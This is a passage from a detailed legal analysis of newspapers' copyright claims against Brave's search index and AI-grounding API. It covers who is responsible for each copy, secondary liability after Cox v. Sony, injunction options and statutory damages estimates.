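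The news publishers filed a 76-page opposition to summary judgment for OpenAI and Microsoft on 23 October. They argue that neither training nor retrieval-augmented generation on their articles is fair use, and that they never gave an implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they told the judge the technology companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely.

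Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers suing OpenAI assert copyright in 10.8 million works. OpenAI has quoted 20 supporting briefs from outsiders, including the US government, and several contain arguments against the market dilution theory. The judge had not ruled when the article appeared on 2 November, the day the newspapers sued Brave, and the press had reported no ruling by 4 December.

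A ruling on training alone would affect Brave only indirectly. A ruling on retrieval would matter much more, particularly one involving Microsoft, which runs both a search engine and a chatbot that uses it. If Microsoft wins on retrieval, Brave will say that it does the same thing for chatbots it doesn't own. It might also argue that the four newspapers can't contest the issue again, since all of them are plaintiffs in the litigation against Microsoft. The newspapers would answer that Microsoft keeps the retrieved text inside its own product, while Brave sells it to other companies. If the court rejected the market dilution theory, that would hurt the newspapers less, because they don't need it to show that a copy of an article competes with the original.

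### One index for two businesses

If selling long passages isn't fair use, the court would still have to decide whether storing the articles in Brave's index is. The same stored copy of a Tribune article may serve both the search engine and the API. News Corp treated the copying and the delivery as separate violations, so under its theory Brave could be liable even for articles no customer received.

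The newspapers could argue that the lawful purpose of Brave's search engine doesn't excuse copies it also makes for sale. Alsup took a similar view of Anthropic's pirated library, which he assessed separately from the training that followed. But Brave obtained its index copy more legitimately than Anthropic obtained the pirated books, at least for pages that Brave could read like any other visitor. Brave's search engine would also need the full text even if the API didn't exist, because it selects each snippet from the whole article to fit the query.

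I think the Second Circuit's cases favour separating the two. In *TVEyes*, the court left the searchable database alone but ruled against the clips. On that approach, Brave Search could keep indexing newspapers and showing 300-character snippets, but Brave would need licences for LLM Context and for AI answers that copy articles at length. The older extra snippets would be the hardest to decide, because they are much shorter than a TVEyes clip but longer than the extracts that Meltwater lost its case for selling.

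## Who is responsible for the copies: Brave, its customers or its users

Brave needs a fair use defence only for copies that the law treats as its own. For other copies, the newspapers have to show that someone else infringed and that Brave is liable for it. A company that copies an article can be liable even if it thought the copying was lawful, but a company that helps someone else copy it may not be, even if it knew the copying would happen.

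Brave, its customers and their users can make at least six copies of one Chicago Tribune article between them.

| Copy | Who makes it | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Text stored in the index | Brave | Whether it is fair use |
| Text sent through the Search API | Brave, or the customer that sent the query | Who chose the article |
| An Ask Brave answer | Brave, or the reader who asked | Whether the question caused the copying |
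| A customer's stored copy | The customer | Whether Brave encouraged it |
| A copy used to train a model | The customer | Whether Brave encouraged it |
| A chatbot's answer | The customer, or its user | Whether the prompt caused the copying |

Responsibility is easiest to assign for the copy in Brave's index. Brave's crawler fetches the article before anyone has searched for it, and Brave decides to keep it. A reader in the Web Discovery Project may have sent Brave the article's address, but didn't ask Brave to copy the page.

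### Who presses the button

To prove direct infringement, a newspaper must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. The defendant must also have caused the copying through what judges call volitional conduct. Courts use this requirement to decide who made a copy when a machine did the work, and a defendant can meet it without intending to infringe. If a student copies a novel on a library's photocopier, the student rather than the library has made the copy.

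The Second Circuit applied this idea to a remote machine in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Cablevision, a cable company, planned to let subscribers record television programmes on hard drives at its premises. When a subscriber chose a programme, Cablevision's system would record it automatically. The court held that the subscriber made the recording, as with a video recorder at home, even though Cablevision ran the equipment and chose which channels to carry.

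The court contrasted this with video-on-demand, where Cablevision picked the individual programmes and made them available in advance. Cablevision had much less control over what subscribers could record, which was one of the court's reasons for not holding it directly liable.

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna. When the subscriber picked a programme, Aereo's equipment tuned the antenna, saved a copy for that person and streamed it over the internet. Aereo argued that the subscriber was doing all this. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Aereo itself performed the programmes publicly, because it closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought under the Copyright Act in 1976. The majority called its holding limited and said a user's choice of content might matter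 with other technologies. The Second Circuit has continued to require volitional conduct.

*Aereo* gives the newspapers only modest help because Brave doesn't much resemble a cable company. Justice Scalia's dissent may help them more. He would have cleared Aereo of direct liability because it "does not make the choice of content", whereas Brave usually does make that choice.

When a chatbot company asks Brave about the city council's budget vote, it doesn't mention the Tribune. Brave's software finds the Tribune's article among billions of pages, selects passages and sends them. That makes Brave's service more like video-on-demand than a video recorder. In *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), the Second Circuit found enough evidence of volitional conduct by an online music storage service that fetched album covers its users hadn't specifically requested.

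The newspapers' most striking examples may be weaker evidence of Brave's responsibility for the copies than everyday searches are. If the Times's tester entered a story's headline and restricted the search to the Times's website, Brave can say that the tester chose the article and its system retrieved it. When a user asks an ordinary question, Brave chooses the article but probably sends only part of it. The newspapers' best evidence would be an ordinary question that returned most of an article.

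Brave has another argument from *Cartoon Network*. The court held that data kept in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds didn't count as copies, because a copy has to last for more than a "transitory duration". This reasoning might cover text passing through Brave's memory on its way to a customer, but it wouldn't cover text that stays in the index.

### Perplexity blames the prompt

Perplexity, one of Brave's alleged customers, is raising the same defence in the same court. The Times and the Tribune sued Perplexity in December 2025, and both cases are before Judge Loretta Preska. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2025) distinguishes an input stage, when Perplexity collects articles and feeds them to language models, from an output stage, when it answers users.

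On 27 February 2026 Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the claims about outputs. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) relies heavily on *Cartoon Network*, arguing that the user presses the button and the answer engine responds automatically. The newspapers had obtained their examples by asking for the contents of a particular article or its first five paragraphs. Perplexity called this "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour. It also objected that the newspapers had given specific examples for only eleven of the millions of works they were suing over.

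Judge Preska never had to decide that motion, because the newspapers amended their complaints on 20 March instead of opposing it. Perplexity (2026) renewed its arguments on 17 April. The newspapers replied on 15 May that Perplexity can't blame users for what its own system produces, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). The press had reported no ruling by 4 December.

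Perplexity now uses this defence routinely. It made the argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica in November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reported, and later against CNN, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

Perplexity stresses that Cablevision wasn't directly liable even though it had "unfettered discretion" over the programming it offered. But Cablevision chose the channels, while the subscriber chose the programme. Perplexity's software chooses the articles unless the user names one, so the defence is stronger for the newspapers' examples, in which the user named an article, than for ordinary questions.

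If Judge Preska accepts the defence, Brave will surely cite her ruling to defend Ask Brave, which also answers questions automatically. The ruling would help Brave much less with its index, because Perplexity denies the newspapers' claim about inputs but didn't ask the judge to dismiss it. That claim covers articles that Perplexity gets from "third-party indices and databases", a description that fits Brave's index.

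### What the Supreme Court decided in *Cox*

If a customer or user makes the copy, the newspapers have to rely on secondary liability. In New York, the test for contributory infringement used to come from *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists* (1971). Under that decision, a defendant was liable if it knew or had reason to know about someone else's infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

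The old test would have favored the newspapers, because Brave allegedly supplied the text and ignored the Times's warnings. But the U.S. Supreme Court changed the law in March 2026 with its decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to infringement. According to the labels, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

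All nine justices agreed that Cox wasn't contributorily liable. Writing for seven of them, Justice Thomas held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intention in just two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

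Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough to make a company secondarily liable. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the Court's majority "seemingly rejected" the older standard of knowledge plus material contribution.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had no good reason to rule out other forms of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She warned that an internet provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website hosts only illegally obtained works.

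### The OpenAI ruling a year earlier

Judge Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York had applied the older test in April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*. The Times, the Daily News and other publishers had argued that if the infringers were ChatGPT's users, OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to the infringement. Stein let the claim proceed. He found it plausible that users had infringed and that the companies at least had reason to know, partly because the Times had told them.

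OpenAI and Microsoft answered that their products had substantial lawful uses. The Supreme Court had ruled for Sony on that ground in 1984, after film studios sued over its Betamax video recorder. Stein disagreed, writing that the earlier Supreme Court cases hadn't dealt with material contribution and were at a later stage of litigation, with more evidence. He added that Sony had no further contact with its customers after a sale, while OpenAI responds to every prompt.

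He then compared OpenAI to the film company in *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911). Kalem made an unauthorized film of the novel *Ben Hur* and sold it to distributors, who arranged screenings. Kalem was liable for the screenings because it had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony had supplied only a machine.

Much of this reasoning no longer holds after *Cox*. Material contribution is no longer a separate basis for liability, as Perplexity notes in its renewed motion. A continuing relationship with users doesn't seem to help the publishers much either, since Cox served its subscribers every month. *Cox* doesn't affect Stein's finding that the publishers had plausibly alleged infringement by users, but the publishers would now also need to allege facts showing that OpenAI intended that infringement.

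The comparison with *Kalem* still applies, but more narrowly. In *Cox*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated *Kalem* as a case about encouragement and quoted its finding that the company had "invoked by advertisement" the infringing use of its films. A company that supplies someone else's work and also advertises an infringing use for it can therefore still be liable.

*Cox* may also affect direct infringement. When the Second Circuit cleared Cablevision of direct infringement in *Cartoon Network*, it said that the company's continuing relationship with subscribers and control over content were more relevant to contributory liability. The Supreme Court has since narrowed contributory liability in *Cox*, so those facts may not count toward either kind of liability. The newspapers could ask the New York court to be more willing to find that Brave makes the copies itself, though a trial judge can't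 overrule *Cartoon Network*.

### Did Brave encourage infringement?

Brave's Search API probably isn't tailored to infringement. Customers can use it, and even LLM Context, to find government documents, product manuals and pages whose owners welcome the attention, and to take facts from any page.

The newspapers will therefore have to prove inducement, and Brave's marketing gives them more evidence of it than the record labels had against Cox. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) explains that the Court's cases separate neutral services from those "designed or promoted for infringement". Cox prohibited infringement in its contracts and sent subscribers warnings, whereas Brave advertised its index for AI training and grounding and once charged extra for the right to store the text.

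Inducement is difficult to prove here because Brave promoted training and grounding, which may or may not be infringement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court's main inducement case, the file-sharing companies courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music. Brave can argue that it encouraged a use it believed was lawful, and that two federal judges in California have since found AI training to be fair use.

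Patent law may help Brave, because the Court wrote in *Cox* that contributory copyright liability tracks patent law. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), it held that a company induces patent infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe, or deliberately avoids finding out. If the New York court applies the same rule to copyright, Brave's honest belief that its customers' use was fair could defeat the claim. The Times's warnings would weaken that defence, but they don't settle whether the use was fair.

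The newspapers can cite the November 2025 ruling that let publishers pursue Cohere. Perplexity acknowledges that, under this ruling, advertising an AI service as a source of news content may count as encouraging infringement, but it disagrees with that reading and notes that the ruling came before *Cox*. It also argues that promising answers based on news isn't the same as promising copies of articles. That argument would be harder for Brave to use, because Brave advertises text that customers can use without visiting the source.

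Inducement is still the newspapers' best argument for contributory liability, and it is strongest for the storage plans. Brave told customers what they could do with stored text and charged them for it. For ordinary searches, Brave's promotion of grounding could equally be read as an invitation to use facts rather than to copy the articles.

### Control and profit

To prove vicarious infringement, the newspapers have to show that Brave had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. They don't have to show that Brave knew about the infringement or intended it. *Cox* didn't change this, because the Supreme Court declined to review the labels' vicarious claim. The appeals court had already rejected that claim because Cox didn't profit directly from its subscribers' infringement.

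In the Second Circuit's classic case, *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), a department store chain let another company run its record counters. The chain took 10% or 12% of the sales, which included bootleg records. The court held the chain liable because it could police the counters and earned money from every bootleg record sold there.

Brave's fee is closer to the department store's percentage than to Cox's subscription, because Brave charges for each request. Brave will answer that it earns the same half a cent whether a search returns a Tribune article or a recipe, and that nobody has shown that customers pay for the newspapers' articles in particular. But the department store also took the same percentage on lawful records. The connection between payment and copying is closer in the storage plans, where customers paid $21 or $36 more per 1,000 requests for permission to keep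 the text. If keeping it was infringement, Brave charged specifically for the infringing act.

Control will be harder to prove. Brave can close a customer's account or leave a publisher out of its results, as News Corp says it did in March 2025. But unlike the department store, which could watch its record counters, Brave can't see what Anthropic does with a passage on Anthropic's own machines. The newspapers may argue that being able to cut off the supply is enough control. That argument is much more convincing for text a customer uses immediately than for a model the customer trained two years ago.

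### The customers' defences are Brave's too

Because secondary liability depends on someone else's infringement, Brave can defeat both secondary counts by proving that its customers' copying was fair use, even though none of those customers is a defendant. Sony won the Betamax case in much this way, because the Supreme Court decided that most people used the recorder to watch programmes later and that this was fair use.

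If courts treat training as fair use, Brave can't be secondarily liable for supplying text for training. If a chatbot reports an article's facts in its own words, the answer may not infringe, though the chatbot company could still have infringed by copying the article beforehand. The ruling Microsoft wants in the OpenAI litigation would therefore help Brave, but Brave could still be liable for its own copies.

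The newspapers also have to identify actual infringement by a customer or user, and their own tests may not count. In *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), the Second Circuit rejected a contributory claim partly because the publisher could show only that its own lawyer had recreated its compilation. Stein distinguished that case in April 2025 because the publishers suing OpenAI had also pointed to widely publicized infringement by the public. The newspapers will need similar evidence against Brave, such as a record that Anthropic received and kept a particular Tribune article. Without it, the Times's 1,291 words are evidence of what the API can do, but offer little proof that any customer infringed.

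Brave may also have trouble proving that its customers' use is fair, because it would need to explain how they store text and train models, and it may not know. The customers could supply documents and witnesses, but they may not want to help establish facts that publishers could later use against them.

### Why the newspapers may have left the customers out

The newspapers haven't publicly explained why they sued only Brave, so any reason is an inference. The law allowed this, since a copyright owner can usually sue a supplier without suing its customers. Owners most often do so when the customers are too numerous or too hard to find. That can't be the reason here, because the newspapers name five well-known companies as customers.

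The newspapers may not have needed to sue all five again. The Times and the Tribune already have cases against Perplexity that cover its use of other companies' indexes. The newspapers may lack evidence against the others. Documents from Brave could show what each customer bought, and the newspapers could use them in later suits. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and in the Second Circuit that period generally starts when they discovered the infringement or should have discovered it.

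Tactics probably mattered as well. If Anthropic and xAI were also defendants, much of the argument would be about training, where AI companies have had some success in court. Suing Brave alone keeps the focus on delivering articles nearly word for word, which is harder to defend. An order against Brave could also cut off several AI companies at once. And the newspapers may hope to sell licences to Brave's customers, although the Times has already sued one potential licensee, OpenAI.

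### Does buying from Brave protect a customer?

Paying Brave doesn't give a customer the newspapers' permission, and not knowing that a copy infringes isn't a defence to direct infringement. In *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944), the Second Circuit held a magazine publisher liable for printing a condensed version of a book, even though it didn't know the book's author had copied from someone else's screenplay.

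A customer doesn't infringe simply by paying for a search, but its computers copy the text when they receive it, and again if they store it or use it for training. The rule that lets people resell a book doesn't cover these copies. The Second Circuit decided in *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018) that transferring a music file makes a new copy, even if the seller deletes the old one.

Perplexity tried a version of the intermediary defence in Reddit's lawsuit over scraped Google results. It argued that it couldn't be liable for "merely buying scraped data" and that too many steps separated it from any wrongdoing, Bloomberg Law reported in January 2026. The judge let most of the case go ahead that summer, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. But that case depended on circumvention and on Perplexity's part in the searches. A company that only buys results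 from Brave's existing index has a better argument that it circumvented nothing.

The customers' main defense is fair use, and buying from Brave could help or hurt it. A customer that paid a well-known search company for public web pages looks better than one that downloaded pirated books. But a customer that kept buying newspaper text after learning that the publishers objected would find it harder to claim that it relied on Brave in good faith. Brave may also have promised to cover large customers' legal losses, as technology suppliers often do, but that promise would protect them only up to the amount Brave could pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books was about 15 times Brave's reported annual revenue.

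## What the newspapers could recover

According to Rijo, the newspapers want money from Brave, including the advertising revenue it earned while blocking their ads, and a court order to stop everything they complain about. When the Times sued Perplexity, it asked for statutory damages, actual damages, Perplexity's profits and a permanent injunction, IPWatchdog reported. Its requests against Brave are probably similar.

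If the newspapers win, the law allows them:

- for copyright infringement, either their actual losses plus Brave's profits, or statutory damages, with legal fees in some cases;
- for the paywall blocker, separate damages that depend on the number of violations;
- for the advertising count, whatever ad revenue the court decides Brave can't fairly keep;
- an injunction.

Winning all three copyright counts wouldn't get the newspapers three payments for the same article. Section 504 of the Copyright Act allows one award of statutory damages per work, however often Brave copied it. If Brave stored a Tribune article once and delivered it a million times, there would still be only one award for that article.

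### What an injunction could require

The newspapers wouldn't automatically get a permanent injunction if they won. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, they would also have to show that money alone wouldn't make up for the harm. Brave could answer that the Times already sells licences, so its articles have a price. But when the Second Circuit applied the *eBay* test to copyright in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), it recognized that owners often struggle to prove how many sales they lost to an infringer.

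The least burdensome court order for Brave would require it to publish a name for its crawler and obey any robots.txt rule that uses that name. This would help every publisher, including those that haven't sued. But it wouldn't affect articles already in the index, and a judge might think it unnecessary if Brave were already barred from the four newspapers' sites.

The court could also order Brave to delete the newspapers' pages and not fetch them again. Brave has apparently done this for News Corp, which says Brave removed its websites from search results in March 2025. News Corp also asked the California court to stop Brave from copying its articles wherever they appeared on the web. An order like that would be harder to obey, because a Tribune story may also be on a partner's website or somebody's blog. Brave would have to compare the pages it crawls with article text supplied by the newspapers.

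If a court ruled that ordinary search is fair use but selling long passages isn't, a limit on the length of extracts would be a suitable remedy. Brave already caps how much text LLM Context returns from one page, so it could lower the cap for particular websites. The limit would have to apply to each article, not just each request, or a customer could collect the rest of the article with a few more searches.

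Brave could remove the paywall blocker setting or make it skip the four newspapers' sites. The advertising count is less likely to change the browser, because unjust enrichment is a claim for money. Brave might have to pay for past ad blocking but still be free to continue blocking ads.

An injunction against Brave probably wouldn't apply to text that its customers already hold. News Corp asked for an order covering indexes "belonging to any third parties", but courts generally can't order a company outside the case to delete its files unless it is acting together with the defendant. To get articles removed from Anthropic's machines, the newspapers would probably have to sue Anthropic.

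### Actual losses and Brave's profits

The newspapers could ask for the licence fee Brave should have paid. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the Second Circuit allowed a designer to seek such a fee after Gap showed his eyewear in an advertisement without his permission. The fee has to reflect the market value of what the defendant used, not what the owner would have liked to charge.

Novaknown suggests using existing licensing deals as a benchmark. At Amazon's reported price of $20 million to $25 million a year, the Times would be owed $70 million to $88 million for the three and a half years between the launch of Brave's API and the lawsuit. That figure is almost certainly too high, because Amazon's deal covers training as well as excerpts, and a company of Brave's size is very unlikely to have agreed to the same price.

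The newspapers can also claim Brave's profits from the infringement, as long as they don't count the same money twice. They have to prove Brave's revenue, and Brave then has to prove its costs and how much of the profit came from sources other than the infringement. In the Gap case, a designer wanted a share of the clothing company's overall revenue, but the Second Circuit held that he could only start from revenue reasonably related to the infringement.

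### What the $100 million measures

The newspapers therefore can't simply claim the "more than $100 million" that the Daily News complaint, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, attributes to publishers' work. Evidence outside the complaint supports Novaknown's reading that the figure is Brave's total revenue.

In The Information's *The Little-Known Search and Browser Startup Generating $100 Million in Annualized Revenue* (2025), Brave's chief business officer, Brian Brown, said the whole company had passed $100 million in annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2025. That figure is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Brave was earning at least $8.3 million a month. Most of the revenue came from search, which includes the API and the ads in Brave's search results.

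Brave's advertising has grown since then. In MediaPost's *Brave's New World*, Brave's advertising chief, Jean-Paul Schmetz, said revenue from search ads rose fivefold in 2025 and cited the company's "nine-figure annualized revenue and profitability". His figures suggest that ads account for a good part of Brave's growth, which News Corp attributes to API sales.

The complaint's sentence could still be true if it refers to several years of sales. If revenue rose steadily from the $26 million that News Corp cites for 2023 to about $100 million in 2025 and stayed there, Brave took in roughly $250 million between the API's launch and the lawsuits. The API would have had to earn about 40% of that to reach $100 million. Even then, its customers were paying for text from the whole web, only some of which came from newspapers.

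Brave hasn't published the API's revenue, so any figure for the newspapers' share is hypothetical. If the API earned $40 million a year and articles from the three Daily News papers made up 1% of the text it delivered, their share would be $400,000 a year before costs. The newspapers would argue for a bigger share because fresh news is worth more to a chatbot company than most web pages. But even a much bigger share would probably fall far short of what statutory damages could bring.

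### How statutory damages work

A copyright owner can choose statutory damages instead of its own losses and the infringer's profits at any time before final judgment. The jury then sets an amount between $750 and $30,000 for each work. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000, which Novaknown says is the figure the Times cites. If Brave proved that it had no reason to think it was infringing, the court could lower the amount to $200.

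In the Second Circuit, infringement is wilful if the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Times will point to its repeated requests that Brave stop. Brave can answer that a company that knew it was breaking the law would be unlikely to ask a court to declare its copying lawful, as Brave did in 2025. Press reports don't mention similar warnings from the other three newspapers, so those papers may find wilfulness harder to prove.

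Section 412 limits statutory damages to works the owner registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. For example, if the Tribune published an investigation on 1 March and Brave copied it the same day, registering it by the end of May would let the Tribune claim statutory damages. If the Tribune waited until July, it could recover its losses and Brave's profits, but not statutory damages or legal fees. Later copying by Brave probably wouldn't change this, since New York courts generally treat it as a continuation of the first infringement.

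The three Daily News papers list their registrations by issue. In the Second Circuit, registering an issue also covers the articles in it that the publisher fully owns. It doesn't cover Associated Press wire stories or articles that appeared only on the newspaper's website. Many of the articles Brave is most likely to have copied are online, so the newspapers will need to match the articles in Brave's index against those they printed and registered.

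The newspapers also face a three-year time limit. They sued on 2 November 2026, so claims for infringement since 2 November 2023 are on time. That period includes all but the API's first six months. Claims for earlier copying can also be on time if the newspapers neither knew nor should have known about it. In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner whose claim is on time can recover damages for infringement more than three years old.

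Brave may argue that the newspapers should have known by July 2023, when the developer Alex Ivanovs published his article about the API. If the court agreed, claims over copying before that date would have expired in July 2026. This would matter mainly for articles that Brave stored years ago and has not copied since, because each new infringement has its own three-year period for suing. In April 2025, Judge Stein rejected a similar argument when OpenAI moved to dismiss older claims against it.

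### Counting by issue or by article

The size of a statutory award depends mainly on what counts as one work. According to Rijo, the Daily News has registered over 9,000 issues, the Chicago Tribune over 15,000 and the Orlando Sentinel over 8,500. Together, these roughly 32,500 issues contain about 2.1 million articles, or about 65 per issue. The Times claims over 10 million registered works.

| What the court counts | Number | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
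|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily News suit, by issue | 32,500 | $24.4 million | $975 million | $4.9 billion |
| Daily News suit, by article | 2.1 million | $1.6 billion | $63 billion | $315 billion |
| Times suit, by the Times's own count | 10 million | $7.5 billion | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |

These sums apply only if the newspapers prove that Brave infringed all the works and that each one qualifies for statutory damages.

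The law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. In *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010), two songwriters had released their songs on albums, and a distributor sold the songs one by one online without a valid licence. The Second Circuit allowed one award per album because the songwriters themselves had issued the songs together, even though the distributor sold them separately and some songs might have had their own copyrights.

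In *EMI Christian v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same court allowed an award for each song because the record companies had also sold the songs individually.

The newspapers resemble the record companies in that they publish each article at its own web address, where people can read or share it without seeing the rest of that day's paper. Brave will answer that readers subscribe to the whole newspaper and that the publishers registered whole issues. The first argument has some force, but the second is weaker because the court in *Bryant* looked at how the owners issued their works, not how they registered them. On balance, the two rulings seem to favour counting by article for articles published separately online and by issue for those that appeared only in print. The Second Circuit doesn't appear to have decided the question for a news website.

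Counting by issue would at least give the newspapers less to prove. They would need to show infringement of only one article in an issue to get an award for the whole issue, while counting by article would require evidence for each of the 2.1 million articles.

The newspapers are unlikely to have that evidence for everything. If the Tribune registered every daily paper, its 15,000 issues would go back 41 years, to before the web existed. Some of those old articles are probably online, but Brave can't have crawled the ones that aren't. A search of Brave's index would show what it holds today, but not necessarily what Brave has deleted.

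The number would fall much further if the court found that indexing was fair use and that only delivering long passages infringed copyright. The newspapers would then need records of what Brave sent to whom, which Brave may not have kept. If they could prove that Brave delivered long passages from 10,000 articles, and each article counted separately, the award would be between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion.

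The Times's figure of 10 million can't be a count of issues, since a daily paper would take more than 27,000 years to publish that many. The US copyright in everything it published before 1931 has expired, so at most about 35,000 issues are still protected. If the court counted those instead, the range would drop to between $26 million and $5.3 billion, plus whatever the Times could claim for online work that never appeared in print.

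### What Brave could pay

Brave could probably survive the smallest of these awards, $24.4 million to the three newspapers. That is about a quarter of its reported annual revenue, and Brown told The Information that the company was generating free cash flow. Brave could not pay $1.6 billion, about 16 times its annual revenue.

Brave could ask the judge to reduce an enormous award as unconstitutional, but the test is hard to meet. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a passenger by 66 cents. It said a penalty fixed by law was invalid only if wholly out of proportion to the offence. An award of $315 billion against a company with Brave's revenue might meet that test, but one of $1 billion might not.

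Anthropic's settlement with book authors is a more realistic benchmark. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, four times the statutory minimum. At that rate, the three Daily News papers would receive $97.5 million if each issue counted as one work and $6.3 billion if each article did.

Brave would probably pay less than Anthropic did. Anthropic had downloaded the books from pirate libraries, and the judge had already ruled that fair use didn't cover keeping them. Brave took at least some of its pages from the newspapers' own websites, and no court has ruled against it. A book is also much longer than a news story and usually sells separately. Anthropic could afford more, too, having raised $13 billion from investors the same week it announced the settlement.

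On the other hand, Anthropic's settlement concerned copies it had kept for itself, while the newspapers accuse Brave of selling copies of their articles. That settlement also covered only past conduct. Brave would presumably want permission to keep using the articles, and would have to pay extra for it.

A very large judgment might be worth less to the newspapers than a moderate settlement, because Brave might be unable to pay it. Aereo, a television streaming company, filed for bankruptcy five months after losing in the Supreme Court in 2014. The broadcasters had claimed more than $99 million from it but settled for $950,000.
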